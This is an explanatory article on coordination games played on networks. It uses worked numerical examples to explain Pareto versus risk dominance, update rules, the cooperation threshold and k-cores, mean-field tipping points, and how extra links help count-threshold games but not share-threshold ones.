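# How Populations on Networks Reach the Best Shared Convention: Cooperation Incentives and Connectivity in Coordination Games

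## What is a coordination game on a network, and when is one outcome better for everyone?

A coordination game is a game in which each player does best by choosing what the others choose, so that several stable outcomes exist. For example, driving on the left works as well as driving on the right, provided everybody keeps to the same side. Technical standards, legal forms and many social customs have the same structure. In *Coordination Games and Local Interactions*, Weidenholzer (2010) gives the example of partly incompatible text editors. It shows why networks matter, because someone choosing an editor has a strong reason to care which one her colleagues use but little reason to care which one most of the world uses.

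The two outcomes are equally good for drivers. In other cases, one outcome is better for everyone, but a population can still settle on the worse one and stay there. Since the early 1990s, economists and later physicists have studied whether players who react only to their neighbours find the better outcome, and whether a bigger reward for it or more links among the players makes this more likely. More links help in some models, have no effect in others and hurt in a few. Much of that disagreement comes from small differences in how the models set up the game.

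### The graph and the payoffs

A network, or graph, is a set of players and the links between pairs of them. Two linked players are neighbours. A player's degree, k, is their number of neighbours, and the connectivity of the network is the average degree. In a complete graph, every player is a neighbour of every other. Links work in both directions, so if Ann's payoff depends on what Bob does, Bob's must depend on what Ann does. Morris (2000), in *Contagion*, treats this as a substantive assumption.

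Each player chooses either A or B and plays it against every neighbour in the same two-person game. The player's payoff is the sum of the payoffs from these games. If players could choose differently for each neighbour, each link would be a separate game and the rest of the graph would not affect it.

A running example will serve throughout. One link pays the player in the row as follows:

| | Neighbour chooses A | Neighbour chooses B |
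|---|---|---|
| Player chooses A | R = 10 | S = 0 |
| Player chooses B | T = 7 | P = 4 |

The payoff letters follow the usual notation, as in Raducha and San Miguel (2021), *Coordination and equilibrium selection in games*. A coordination game needs R > T and P > S, so that matching is better than not matching whatever the neighbour does. The example also has T > P, which makes it a stag hunt. The name comes from a story in which a hunter needs a partner to catch a stag, which feeds everyone well, but can catch a hare alone. Choosing B is like hunting the hare, because it gives some payoff whatever the neighbour does.

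### Equilibrium and convention

In a Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by being the only one to change their choice. A convention is an equilibrium in which the whole population makes the same choice. The running example has two conventions on any graph. If everyone chooses A, a player with k neighbours earns 10k and would earn 7k by switching to B. If everyone chooses B, the same player earns 4k and would earn nothing by switching to A.

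Whether there are further equilibria depends on the graph. *Evolution of Coordination in Social Networks* (Tomassini and Pestelacci, 2018) cites a theorem that the conventions are the only equilibria on a complete graph, while both choices may coexist in equilibrium on an incomplete one. On a complete graph, everyone is linked to everyone else, so each A-player has one fewer A-neighbour than each B-player. If A-players have enough A-neighbours to keep choosing A, B-players would gain by switching to A.

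Suppose eight players are split into two groups of four, and each player is linked to the three others in their group and to one player in the other group. If the first group chooses A and the second chooses B, each A-player earns 30 and would earn 25 by switching, while each B-player earns 19 and would earn 10 by switching. No player gains by switching alone, although all eight would earn 40 each if everyone chose A. *Awareness in collective decision-making* (2026) describes such equilibria as coordination inside each group and diversity across the population. Which of them exist depends on both the structure of the network and how much better one choice is than the other.

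### Better for everyone, or safer

In *A General Theory of Equilibrium Selection in Games* (1988), John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten sought rational criteria that would pick exactly one equilibrium in every game. Two of their criteria appear throughout the literature on coordination.

An equilibrium is Pareto-dominant if it gives every player a higher payoff than any other equilibrium does. (Harsanyi and Selten call this "payoff-dominant", and many authors call it "efficient".) The A-convention is Pareto-dominant because it gives each player 10 per link, against 4 for the B-convention. Risk dominance compares the choices when a player does not know what the opponent will do. In a symmetric game with two choices, the risk-dominant equilibrium is the one whose choice has the higher average payoff against an opponent who is equally likely to make either choice. Against such an opponent, A averages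 5 (from 10 and 0) and B averages 5.5 (from 7 and 4). The B-convention is therefore risk-dominant by a small margin, and the two criteria select different conventions.

*Strategic Equilibrium* (van Damme, 2002) gives an equivalent test for risk dominance. The risk-dominant equilibrium is the one with the larger product of the two players' losses from deviating alone. A player loses 10 − 7 = 3 by leaving the A-convention and 4 − 0 = 4 by leaving the B-convention. The products are 3 × 3 = 9 for A and 4 × 4 = 16 for B, so B risk-dominates.

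When the criteria conflict, Harsanyi and Selten gave priority to Pareto dominance, arguing that rational players can rely on one another's collective rationality. Van Damme is not fully convinced, because of an objection by Robert Aumann. Aumann argued that even if two players talk beforehand and agree on A, the agreement gives neither of them any information about what the other will do. A player who secretly intends to play B earns 7 if the other is persuaded to play A and only 4 otherwise, so everyone has a reason to propose A, whatever they intend to play. Harsanyi and Selten conceded in their postscript that anyone who wants rational players to reach the Pareto-dominant equilibrium has to write that into the definition of rationality from the start.

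The same chapter explains a result by Carlsson and van Damme that goes further towards safety. Their players face a stag hunt in which mutual risk-taking pays 4 each, a lone risk-taker gets 0, mutual safety pays x each and a lone safe player gets x + 1. Each player observes x with a slight error. Above x = 3, the safe choice is better whatever the other player does. A player who observes a value just under 3 knows that the other may well have seen one above it, and so also plays safe. The same reasoning then applies to slightly lower values, and so on down to x = 1.5. Similar reasoning starts below x = 0, where the risky choice is always better, and extends up to 1.5. Players therefore play safe above 1.5 and take the risk below it, so they always choose the risk-dominant equilibrium. At x = 2 they play safe even though both know that joint risk-taking would pay about twice as much. By 1995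 Harsanyi himself was proposing a theory that did not compare payoffs between equilibria.

This argument is strong for two people who reason through many steps about what the other must be thinking, but it is less clear how it applies to someone choosing a text editor. Most work on networks assumes much simpler players, who look at their neighbours and adjust their own choices.

### How many neighbours does it take?

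Suppose a player has k neighbours, of whom m choose A. Choosing A earns mR + (k − m)S, and choosing B earns mT + (k − m)P. Collecting terms, A is at least as good when

m(R − T) ≥ (k − m)(P − S),

and dividing by k turns this into a condition on the fraction of neighbours who choose A:

m/k ≥ q, where q = (P − S) / ((R − T) + (P − S)).

The share threshold q is 4/(3 + 4) = 4/7, or about 57%, in the running example. A player with three neighbours therefore needs at least two of them playing A to prefer A, a player with four needs at least three, and a player with seven is indifferent when four play A.

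The two quantities in the formula are the losses from deviating alone, 3 and 4, so q also measures risk. B is risk-dominant exactly when q is above one half. Raising the reward for joint A from R = 10 to 11 lowers q to 1/2, and raising it to 12 lowers q to 4/9, which makes the A-convention risk-dominant as well as Pareto-dominant. *Cascading Behavior in Networks* (Easley and Kleinberg, 2010) shows that a small change of this kind can have a large effect. In its game, neighbours get 3 each from joint A, 2 each from joint B and nothing from a mismatch, so q is 2/5. On a network of 17 people, A spreads from two initial adopters to a few more and then stops. Raising the payoff of joint A from 3 to 4 lowers q to 1/3, and A then spreads to the whole network.

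The degree k cancels out of the formula, so a player with a hundred neighbours needs the same share as a player with seven. This doesn't hold in models where cooperating has a fixed cost.

Subtracting 7 from both payoffs that a player can get from an A-neighbour leaves the threshold at 4/7, and Morris's analysis uses this freedom to rewrite payoffs. Joint A now gives each player 3, playing B against A gives 0, and the rest of the table is unchanged. The B-convention is now better for everyone, with a payoff of 4 against 3. Yet players who care only about their best choice against current neighbours behave identically in the two games. So if such a population ends up on A in the original game, the reason cannot be that A is better for everyone.

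### Three update rules

Researchers mostly use one of three rules for how players revise their choices, and Raducha and San Miguel compare all three.

- Best response: the player picks whatever would pay most against the neighbours' current choices. The rule is "myopic", since the player makes no forecast of what the neighbours will do next.
- Proportional imitation: the player looks at one neighbour at random and, if that neighbour earned more, copies the neighbour's choice with probability (payoff gap)/Φ. The constant Φ, usually the largest gap possible, keeps the probability between 0 and 1. Szabó and Fáth's review *Evolutionary games on graphs* credits the rule to Helbing and Schlag. Physicists often call it the replicator rule.
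- Imitate-the-best: the player copies the highest-earning neighbour, provided that neighbour earned more than the player did. Nowak and May introduced it to games on networks, according to *Promotion of cooperation on networks* (2009), where it appears under its other name, unconditional imitation.

A small example shows how they differ. Everyone has three neighbours. Ann chooses B. Her neighbour Bob chooses A, and her other two neighbours, Carl and Dina, choose B. Bob's other two neighbours choose A, and all of Carl's and Dina's other neighbours choose B. With the payoffs of the running example, Ann earns 7 + 4 + 4 = 15, Bob earns 20, and Carl and Dina earn 12 each. Now only Ann gets a chance to revise her choice.

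Under best response she stays with B, because switching to A would lower her payoff from 15 to 10. Only one of her three neighbours plays A, well short of the 4/7 needed to make A the better choice. Under imitate-the-best she switches to A, because Bob's payoff of 20 is higher than her own and the highest among her neighbours. Under proportional imitation she compares her payoff with Bob's with probability 1/3. If she does, she copies him with probability 5/30, because his payoff is 5 higher than hers and payoffs with three neighbours can range from 0 to 30. Her overall chance of switching is 1 in 18.

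If Ann copies Bob, her payoff falls from 15 to 10, because Bob's success came from his neighbours and she has different ones. As Cimini (2014) points out in *Evolutionary network games*, copying a better earner can lower the copier's payoff in the next round, so imitation may settle in a state that is not a Nash equilibrium. Best response without mistakes can settle only in a Nash equilibrium.

But Ann's move also changes the payoffs she sees next. Bob now has three A-neighbours and earns 30, while Carl and Dina earn 15 each. A best responder in Ann's place would go straight back to B. Under proportional imitation, she goes back with probability 1/9 (a 2/3 chance of looking at Carl or Dina, times a 5/30 chance of copying them). Under imitate-the-best, she copies Bob, who earns the most, and stays with A.

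Imitators also react to the payoff change that best responders ignore. In the rewritten game, where playing A together earns 3 and a lone B earns 0, Ann starts with 8 and Bob with 6, so no imitator in her position would copy him. Neither kind of imitator can bring back a choice that nobody makes any more, because once everyone chooses B, for example, there is no A-player left to copy.

### Why the better convention is not guaranteed

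A population is homogeneous when its players all have the same payoff rule and differ only in their place on the graph, as all the players so far have. (Cimini and other physicists also use the word in a different sense, for networks whose players have similar degrees.) Players in a homogeneous population have no conflict of interest over which convention to share, unlike players who prefer different conventions. In the running example, every player would vote for A.

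Yet rational choice alone does not determine which convention arises. As Weidenholzer explains, both conventions are strict equilibria, meaning that anyone who deviates alone is worse off, and no refinement of Nash equilibrium can rule out a strict equilibrium. The outcome must therefore depend on the starting point, the update rule, the players' mistakes and the graph.

The effect of the starting point is easiest to see in a very large population where everyone interacts with everyone. *Evolutionary game theory* (Roca, Cuesta and Sánchez, 2009) describes the standard model, in which the population ends with everyone on A if the share starting on A is above a tipping point, and with everyone on B if it is below. The tipping point equals q, which is 57% in the running example, so a population that starts with 60% on A ends on A, and one that starts with 50% on A ends on B. The paper's own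 stag hunt has payoffs of 1, 0.01, 0.8 and 0.2 in place of 10, 0, 7 and 4, which puts the tipping point at about 49%.

Without mistakes, a population that has reached a convention stays there for good. With rare mistakes it can jump from one convention to the other, and over a long enough time it may spend nearly all of its days in just one of them. Which one is still an active research question. *Entropic Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning and Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games* (2026) finds that the players' attitude to risk can tip the balance in large populations: sufficiently risk-seeking players end up at the Pareto-dominant equilibrium, and sufficiently risk-averse ones at the equilibrium with the better worst case. (In the running example that is B, which never pays less than 4 per link.)

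In the earlier example of eight players in two groups of four, the A-group kept playing A indefinitely. If every missing link is added, each A-player faces three A's and four B's, and earns 30 but would earn 37 with B. The B-players are indifferent and don't switch. If players revise one at a time by best response, the other A-players follow the first one to switch, and all eight end up on B. The extra links eliminated the better choice here, but it would be a mistake to generalise from this example. Roca, Cuesta and Sánchez simulated many two-choice games under several update rules and concluded that network structure has no general effect on such games. Even for a single type of network, the effect on cooperation depends largely on the game and the update rule.

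## How large must the incentive be before everyone cooperates?

Learning a language that only some of one's friends speak takes a fixed effort, and the effort pays off more with each friend who also learns it. Galeotti, Goyal and colleagues (2006), in *Network Games*, describe a simple coordination game with this structure. Each player either cooperates or doesn't, and the payoffs are as follows:

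- a cooperator with m cooperating neighbours earns αm − c
- a non-cooperator earns 0.

The cooperation incentive, α, is the gain from each cooperating neighbour. A cooperator incurs the cost, c, only once, however many neighbours they have. The model assumes that α is positive but smaller than c, so the gain from one cooperating neighbour never covers the cost.

A player therefore gains from cooperating when m is greater than c/α. This is a count threshold because it depends on the number of cooperating neighbours, not their share. With c = 0.5 and α = 0.1, the threshold is 5, so a player with six cooperating neighbours gains 0.1 by joining them, one with five breaks even, and one with four loses 0.1. At α = 0.2, three cooperating neighbours are enough.

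Players in this game cannot free-ride, because a non-cooperator gets nothing from cooperating neighbours. Cooperating is therefore not a sacrifice, despite what the word may suggest, and the only reason to hold back is that too few neighbours may cooperate.

If everyone cooperates, a player with k links earns αk − c. Full cooperation is a convention exactly when this payoff is above 0 for every player. Cimini states the condition in terms of the least connected player, so that α must exceed c divided by the smallest degree in the network. When α = 0.1 and c = 0.5, a single player with four links keeps full cooperation from being a convention, even if everyone else has a hundred. Universal non-cooperation is a convention on every graph, because a lone cooperator earns −c.

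There are often equilibria in which only some players cooperate. Galeotti and colleagues give the example of seven players in two separate groups, one of three and one of four, with everyone linked to all the others in their group. Either group can cooperate while the other doesn't. With c = 0.5 and α = 0.3, cooperation gives each member a payoff of 0.1 in the group of three and 0.4 in the group of four. At α = 0.2, only the group of four can sustain it.

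### The largest group that can cooperate

On most graphs, some players have too few links for cooperation ever to be worthwhile. To find out how many of the others can still cooperate, we delete every player with fewer than c/α links. This may leave some of their neighbours with too few links, so we delete those too, and continue until everyone left has at least c/α links to others who are left. Graph theorists call what remains a k-core, where k is the required number of links, not a player's degree. Gagnon and Goyal (2015), in *Social Structure, Markets and Inequality*, use almost the same idea in a model where people choose between exchange with friends and exchange in a market.

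For example, let c = 0.5 and α = 0.2, so that a cooperator needs three cooperating neighbours. Ann, Bob, Carl and Dina are all linked to one another. Eve is linked to Ann, Bob and Fred, and Fred's only other link is to Carl. Fred has only two links, so he drops out first. That leaves Eve with two, so she drops out as well. The other four each still have three links to one another, so they form the core. If they cooperate, each earns 0.1.

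No equilibrium can have more cooperators than this. Fred would not cooperate even if all his neighbours did, and once he is removed, Eve would not cooperate even if all her other neighbours did. The remaining four will cooperate as long as the others in the core do. Langtry, Taylor and Zhang point out in *Network Threshold Games* (2024) that the deletion procedure is the same as best response starting from full cooperation.

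The largest equilibrium is also the best one for every player. In any equilibrium a player earns αm − c or 0, whichever is larger, and every player has at least as many cooperating neighbours in the largest equilibrium as in any other. For games in which neighbours' cooperation always benefits a player, Langtry and colleagues also prove that no group of players could agree on a deviation from the largest equilibrium that benefits them all and that they would then stick to. They further show that if players chose one after another, each seeing the earlier choices and reasoning ahead, they would reach the largest equilibrium whatever the order. This suggests that when a population cooperates less than the core allows, the cause is a failure to coordinate.

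Adding a link between Fred and Dina gives Fred three links while Eve keeps hers, so the procedure deletes nobody. All six can now cooperate, instead of only four. Everyone's payoff rises, to 0.3 each for the original four and 0.1 each for Eve and Fred.

Adding links can never shrink the core, because players who survived the deletion before keep all their links to one another and so still survive. This relies on a property that Galeotti and colleagues single out, which is that a link to a non-cooperator doesn't change a player's payoff. In the pairwise game of the running example, by contrast, a link to a B-player makes A less attractive. A larger incentive can also help, because it lowers the number of links a player needs. But neither change is certain to have an effect. Langtry and colleagues show that strengthening one link may change nothing, or may set off a chain of changes limited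 only by the size of the network.

### Where a population can get to from its starting point

Gagnon and Goyal study only the best equilibrium, to set coordination problems aside. At the other extreme, a population that starts with no cooperators and follows best response never begins to cooperate, however large the core is, because nobody has a cooperating neighbour.

For starting points in between, *On the equilibrium lattice of supermodular games* (Neary, 2026) gives a way to find the lowest and highest equilibria that best response can reach. In a supermodular game, cooperation becomes more attractive as more of the others cooperate. Players reach the lowest equilibrium if those who want to stop cooperating do so first, until nobody else wants to stop, and then those who want to start do so. They reach the highest if the order is reversed. If players revise one at a time, any equilibrium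 they reach lies between these two.

With the extra link in place, the six friends cannot reach full cooperation if only Ann, Bob and Carl cooperate at the start, whatever order they move in. Each friend prefers to cooperate only if at least three neighbours do. Ann, Bob and Carl have two cooperating neighbours each, so they would rather stop, while Dina has three and would rather start. If Ann revises first, she stops, Bob and Carl follow, and nobody cooperates. If Dina revises first, all four then have three cooperating neighbours and keep cooperating. Eve and Fred now have two each, so each would join only if the other did. Cooperation therefore stops spreading at four people, although all six would be better off if everyone cooperated.

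Neary also proves that the range between the lowest and highest reachable equilibria never widens as players revise their choices. For example, once Ann has stopped cooperating, no later best response can bring cooperation back.

### The critical incentive

A network of thousands of players has too many possible orders of moves to trace, so Cimini uses a mean-field approximation, which replaces each player's actual neighbours with the population average. If everyone has k links and a share ρ of the population cooperates, the average cooperator has kρ cooperating neighbours and earns αkρ − c, while a non-cooperator earns 0.

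Under proportional imitation, the chance that the player who revises is a non-cooperator and looks at a cooperator is (1 − ρ)ρ. The chance of a cooperator looking at a non-cooperator is the same. If cooperators earn more, only the non-cooperators copy, with probability (αkρ − c)/Φ. If cooperators earn less, only the cooperators copy, with probability (c − αkρ)/Φ. Both cases give the same equation for the change in ρ:

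dρ/dt = (s/Φ) · ρ(1 − ρ)(αkρ − c),

where s is the fraction of players who revise in each round and Φ is the constant from the imitation rule.

The share stops changing at ρ = 0, at ρ = 1 and at ρ = c/(αk). This last value is unstable. Just above it cooperators earn more than non-cooperators, so their share grows, which raises their payoff further. Just below it they earn less, and their share shrinks to nothing. So c/(αk) is a tipping share, and a population that starts at ρ₀ ends in full cooperation if ρ₀ > c/(αk). Rearranging gives the critical incentive:

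α > c/(kρ₀).

Suppose c = 0.5, α = 0.1 and half the population cooperates at the start. With 9 links each, the tipping share is 0.5/0.9 = 0.556, so half is too few. The average cooperator has 4.5 cooperating neighbours and loses 0.05. As some cooperators give up, the rest lose more, until nobody cooperates. With 12 links each, the tipping share is 0.5/1.2 = 0.417. The average cooperator has six cooperating neighbours and gains 0.1, and everyone ends up cooperating. The outcomes differ only because of the three extra links, since the payoff rule and the starting share are the same.

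| Links per player (k) | Full cooperation pays above α = c/k | Critical incentive c/(kρ₀) | Tipping share at α = 0.1 | Outcome at α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.083 | 0.167 | 0.833 | nobody cooperates |
| 9 | 0.056 | 0.111 | 0.556 | nobody cooperates |
| 12 | 0.042 | 0.083 | 0.417 | everyone cooperates |
| 20 | 0.025 | 0.050 | 0.250 | everyone cooperates |

In this formula, doubling the number of links has the same effect as doubling the incentive, doubling the starting share or halving the cost. But extra links change the outcome only if they bring the tipping share below the starting share. In the table, going from 6 links to 9 doesn't change the outcome, and neither does going from 12 to 20. In *Effects of Network Characteristics on Reaching the Payoff-Dominant Equilibrium in Coordination Games*, Buskens and Snijders (2015) simulated a pairwise game on more than 100,000 small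 networks and similarly found that network structure mattered only for a limited range of payoffs.

Best response leads to much the same prediction. If half the population cooperates and everyone has 9 links, about 25% of players have six or more cooperating neighbours and want to cooperate. About 50% have four or fewer and don't, and the rest are indifferent, so cooperation declines. With 12 links, 61% have six or more and only 19% have four or fewer, so cooperation spreads. Cimini could not solve the general equation for best response exactly. A rough approximation gives the same critical incentive, but it predicts that populations whose starting share of cooperators is near the tipping point settle on partial cooperation.

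### When cooperation would pay but does not arise

If each player has k links, full cooperation gives everyone a positive payoff when α exceeds c/k. The population reaches full cooperation only if α exceeds c/(kρ₀), which is higher because ρ₀, the fraction cooperating at the start, is less than 1. Between these two values, cooperation dies out even though everyone would gain from full cooperation. With 9 links per player and half the population cooperating at the start, this range runs from 0.056 to 0.111. The worked example, at α = 0.1, falls within it, so each player ends up with a payoff of 0 instead of the 0.4 they would get under full cooperation.

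The width of the range depends on the share of players who cooperate at the start. If half do, the incentive must be twice as large as the one that would make full cooperation worthwhile. If a tenth do, it must be ten times as large. Since α can't exceed c in this model, there may be no incentive large enough. The condition α > c/(kρ₀) requires kρ₀ > 1, which means that the average player has more than one cooperating neighbour at the start.

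The population can't move gradually from no cooperation to full cooperation, because the average payoff falls before it rises. In the mean-field approximation, the average payoff is ρ(αkρ − c). With k = 9 links and α = 0.1, this is 0 when nobody cooperates and about −0.07 when 28% do. It returns to 0 at the tipping share of 56%. Below that share, anyone who starts cooperating loses by it, unless their neighbours are unusually cooperative.

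All this assumes that everyone has the same number of links. On a random graph, where they don't, part of the range has a different explanation. The standard random graph, named after Erdős and Rényi, has a link between each pair of players with the same fixed probability, independently of all other pairs. Janson and Luczak (2005), in *A simple solution to the k-core problem*, give a short proof of a result by Pittel, Spencer and Wormald on when a large graph of this kind has a core. If members need at least j links to one another, with j no smaller than 3, a core appears once the average degree passes the minimum, over all μ > 0, of

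μ / P(a Poisson variable with mean μ is at least j − 1).

The number is j − 1 because a neighbour who already has a link to a core member needs only j − 1 others.

The core appears suddenly as the average degree rises. *Introduction to graphs* reports that for j = 3 the core is absent just below an average degree of about 3.35 and contains about 27% of the players just above it. The formula puts this threshold at about 8.4 for j = 6 and about 9.9 for j = 7. A random graph with average degree 9 therefore has a core in which each player has at least six links to other members, but no core in which each has at least seven.

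At α = 0.1, there is an equilibrium in which about 83% of players cooperate and every one of them gains. A population that starts with 30% cooperators is far below the tipping share and will not reach that equilibrium, so this is a true coordination failure. If α is below 0.083, a cooperator needs at least seven cooperating neighbours, and the only equilibrium is one where nobody cooperates. Full cooperation would still raise the average payoff if α is above 0.056, but it would unravel under best response because the least connected players would stop cooperating and their neighbours would follow.

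### Simulations on random graphs

Cimini, Castellano and Sánchez (2015), in *Dynamics to Equilibrium in Network Games*, tested the formula by simulation. They set c = 0.5, started with a random half of the players cooperating, and let a tenth of the players revise their choices in each round. They varied α between 0 and 0.5 and averaged the results over 20 runs. One set of simulations used random graphs with average degree 9 and various numbers of players, and another used 1,000 players and various average degrees. Whenever a run reached a Nash equilibrium, they switched one random player's choice to see whether the population would move to another equilibrium.

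Under proportional imitation, the outcome changed abruptly from no cooperation to full cooperation as α increased, except on networks where a few players have very many links, where the change was gradual. The jump came at a smaller incentive than c/(kρ₀), so cooperation was somewhat easier to reach than the formula predicts. The gap narrowed as the average degree grew. Increasing the network's size alone seems unlikely to close it, although Cimini describes it as closing when the network becomes infinitely large. In a graph with average degree 9, players still differ in how many neighbours they have and how many of those cooperate, however many players there are.

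Unequal degrees probably explain part of the gap. Players with many links are more likely to be someone's neighbour, so the cooperators that others observe have more links than average and tend to earn more. Cimini's refined formula accounts for this by replacing k with the average of k² divided by the average of k. On a random graph, that ratio is one more than the average degree. For an average degree of 9, the critical incentive falls from 0.111 to 0.100, which puts the worked example close to the threshold for collapse on a random graph. For an average degree of 50, it falls only from 0.0200 to 0.0196.

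Full cooperation reached through imitation can hurt some players. In a random graph with average degree 9, about 5% of players have four links or fewer, and at α = 0.1 they lose by cooperating even when all their neighbours do. They would be better off stopping but have no non-cooperator to copy, so the final state is not a Nash equilibrium. The simulations with imitation reached the equilibrium in which nobody cooperates, but none in which only some players do.

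Best response also produced an abrupt jump in cooperation on random graphs. Cimini and colleagues attribute this to the players' similar degrees, which make them switch at similar values of α. Just above the jump, however, the population settled into many different equilibria with partial cooperation. Small groups like Ann's can keep cooperating when the players around them each have one cooperating neighbour too few to join them. Best responders with fewer than c/α links never cooperate, so a few players still don't cooperate in some equilibria with high cooperation.

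Cimini and colleagues conclude from the mixed equilibria that more rational players can reach higher payoffs. This is true compared with no cooperation, but the average payoff can be lower than under full cooperation. In a mixed equilibrium, poorly connected players avoid a loss, but their cooperating neighbours miss out on a gain.

On sparse graphs, neither rule led to full cooperation. With 1,000 players, a random graph usually falls into separate pieces when the average degree is below about 7. Under imitation, an isolated player has nobody to imitate and keeps their initial choice for good, so the population can't become fully cooperative or fully non-cooperative. Non-cooperation also spreads easily within small, poorly connected pieces, even when α is high. Under best response, players with no links or only one never cooperate, because α is smaller than c. According to the core formula,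 even an incentive just below the cost can sustain cooperation among at most 77% of the players when the average degree is 3.

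## Why do extra links help in one kind of game and not in another?

In the baseline game, raising the number of links per player from 9 to 12 turned universal non-cooperation into full cooperation. Extra links have no such effect in the running example (payoffs of 10, 0, 7 and 4), because a player needs 4/7 of their neighbours to choose A before choosing it too, however many neighbours they have.

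Extra links help in the baseline because a non-cooperating neighbour takes nothing away from a cooperator's payoff. The gains from cooperating neighbours only have to cover the cost c, which doesn't grow with the neighbourhood. With c = 0.5 and α = 0.1, a cooperator with four cooperating neighbours out of ten loses 0.1, while one with eight out of twenty gains 0.3. In the running example, each A-neighbour adds 3 to the advantage of choosing A, but each B-neighbour subtracts 4. A player with four A-neighbours and six B-neighbours would earn 40 from A and 52 from B. If the neighbourhood doubles and the mix stays the same, the payoffs become 80 and 104, so B is still better.

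Centola and Macy (2007), in *Complex Contagions and the Weakness of Long Ties*, make the same distinction for social behaviour in general. They point out that a share threshold rests on an often hidden assumption that people who haven't adopted a behaviour influence others against it. Under a count threshold, those people have no effect. Adding random links can therefore only help a behaviour spread under a count threshold, but under a share threshold it can hold back a behaviour that people adopt only after seeing several others do so.

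### The baseline as a pairwise game

If every player has k links, we can rewrite the baseline as a pairwise game by spreading the cost evenly over the links, so that each link bears c/k. A cooperator with m cooperating neighbours then earns

αm − c = m(α − c/k) + (k − m)(−c/k).

This is the payoff from a pairwise game with R = α − c/k, S = −c/k and T = P = 0. Putting these values into the formula for the share threshold gives

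q = (c/k) / (α − c/k + c/k) = c/(αk).

This is the same as the tipping share in the mean-field approximation. A player with more links needs a smaller share because the same cost is spread more thinly, which raises both R and S. Extra links in the baseline thus change the pairwise game itself. With c = 0.5 and α = 0.1, the game changes as follows:

| Links per player (k) | Both cooperate (R) | Lone cooperator (S) | Share threshold (q) | Full cooperation is |
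|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | −0.025 | −0.125 | 1.25 | worse for everyone |
| 5 | 0 | −0.100 | 1.00 | no better than non-cooperation |
| 8 | 0.038 | −0.063 | 0.63 | Pareto-dominant only |
| 10 | 0.050 | −0.050 | 0.50 | Pareto-dominant, and tied on risk |
| 16 | 0.069 | −0.031 | 0.31 | Pareto-dominant and risk-dominant |

Below 5 links, cooperation doesn't cover its cost even when everyone cooperates. Between 5 and 10 links, cooperation is Pareto-dominant (better for everyone), but non-cooperation is risk-dominant (the safer choice). Above 10 links, cooperation is both Pareto-dominant and risk-dominant. In general, cooperation becomes Pareto-dominant above c/α links and risk-dominant above 2c/α.

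The second boundary also explains the critical incentive in the simulations by Cimini and colleagues. They started with half the players cooperating (ρ₀ = 1/2), which makes the condition α > c/(kρ₀) equivalent to q < 1/2. Their formula therefore predicts full cooperation exactly when cooperation is risk-dominant.

If the cost grew in proportion to the number of links, the advantage of having more links would disappear. Dall'Asta (2021) studies such a game in *Coordination problems on networks revisited*. An adopter earns 1 for each adopting neighbour, and a non-adopter earns a fixed amount θ for each link. A player with k links therefore gives up θk by adopting, so the choice is the same as in the baseline with α = 1 and c = θk. The share threshold is then θ for every k.

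When players have different numbers of links, no single pairwise game matches the baseline, because the share threshold differs from player to player. *Behavioral Communities and the Atomic Structure of Networks* (2017) notes that share and count thresholds allow the same conventions when all players have the same number of links. On other networks, it finds share thresholds whose conventions no count threshold can reproduce, and count thresholds whose conventions no share threshold can reproduce.

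Langtry and colleagues put both rules on one scale by dividing the weight of each link by the number of adopters the player needs. A player then adopts when their links to adopters have a total weight of at least 1. In the running example, a player with 7 links needs four adopters, so each link weighs 1/4. A player with 14 links needs eight, so each link weighs 1/8. The combined weight of all the player's links is 1.75 in both cases. In the baseline with a threshold of five, every link weighs 1/5, so going from 7 to 14 links raises the combined weight from 1.4 to 2.8.

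### Spread from a small group

So far the starting share has been a fixed fraction of the population. A new convention often starts with far fewer people, and Morris asks when a choice can spread from a finite group to an infinite population. In his model, each player has a limited number of neighbours and everyone plays a best response. The contagion threshold of a network is the largest q at which the choice can spread from some finite group to everyone.

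Morris proves that the contagion threshold is never above 1/2. If q is more than a half, anyone who switches to A has more neighbours playing A than B. Each switch therefore reduces the number of links between A-players and B-players by at least one, because the switching player's links to A-players leave this count and their links to B-players enter it. The count starts at a finite number and can't go below zero, so the spread must stop. If the first group has 100 links to outsiders, at most 100 other players can ever join it, even if nobody in the group goes back to B.

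So a choice can spread in this way only if it is risk-dominant or tied. In the running example, A needs 4/7 of a player's neighbours, so it cannot spread this way on any network. B needs only 3/7, so it can spread along a line where each player has one neighbour on either side. Two adjacent B-players keep choosing B because half of their neighbours do. The players next to them also have one B-neighbour out of two, so they switch, and the switching continues down the line until everyone's payoff has fallen from 20 to 8.

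A threshold below one half is necessary but often not sufficient. Morris works out the exact contagion threshold for several regular structures, including these:

| Network | Neighbours per player | Contagion threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Line, one neighbour on each side | 2 | 1/2 |
| Line, ten neighbours on each side | 20 | 1/2 |
| Square grid without diagonals | 4 | 1/4 |
| Square grid with diagonals | 8 | 3/8 |
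| Square grid, everyone up to three rows and columns away | 48 | 7/16 |
| Chain of nine-player groups, each player linked to one person in each adjacent group | 10 | 1/10 |

Going from the simple line to the simple grid doubles the number of neighbours and halves the threshold, but adding more neighbours on the grid raises it again, so the number of links alone doesn't determine the threshold. These thresholds also depend on A starting in a single finite group. Morris cites work by Lee and Valentinyi suggesting that if a small random fraction of players start with A, A takes over the simple grid whenever q is below 1/2.

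### Groups that block the spread

The low threshold for the chain of groups comes from what Morris calls cohesion. A group is p-cohesive if every member has at least a fraction p of their neighbours inside it. In the chain, two adjacent groups of nine form a 0.9-cohesive set, since each member has nine of their ten neighbours within it. If everyone in the set plays B, at most one of a member's ten neighbours plays A, so nobody switches unless q is 1/10 or less.

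More generally, a group of B-players never switches to A if every member has more than a fraction 1 − q of their neighbours in the group. Morris shows that only such cohesive groups can stop A from spreading from a finite group to the rest of the network.

Cohesion also determines when two conventions can coexist. A slide presentation by Vanelli, Arditti and colleagues (2019), *On network games with coordinating and anti-coordinating agents*, states Morris's condition that the A-players must form a q-cohesive group and the B-players a (1 − q)-cohesive one. The two groups of four from the beginning meet this condition because each member has three of their four neighbours in their own group, and 3/4 is more than both 4/7 and 3/7. Adding all the missing links cut that share to 3/7, which is too small to sustain A and exactly enough to sustain B.

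The same change would have done no harm in the baseline, where added links never shrink the largest group that can cooperate.

The same contrast appears on a line where each player has r neighbours on each side. The first player beyond the edge of a long block of adopters has exactly half of their neighbours in the block, whatever r is. In the running example, half is too few for A, so A never advances. In the baseline with a threshold of five, the same player has r cooperating neighbours. At r = 4, they would lose 0.1 by cooperating, so the block doesn't grow. At r = 6, they would gain 0.1, and cooperation spreads along the whole line from as few as seven adjacent players.

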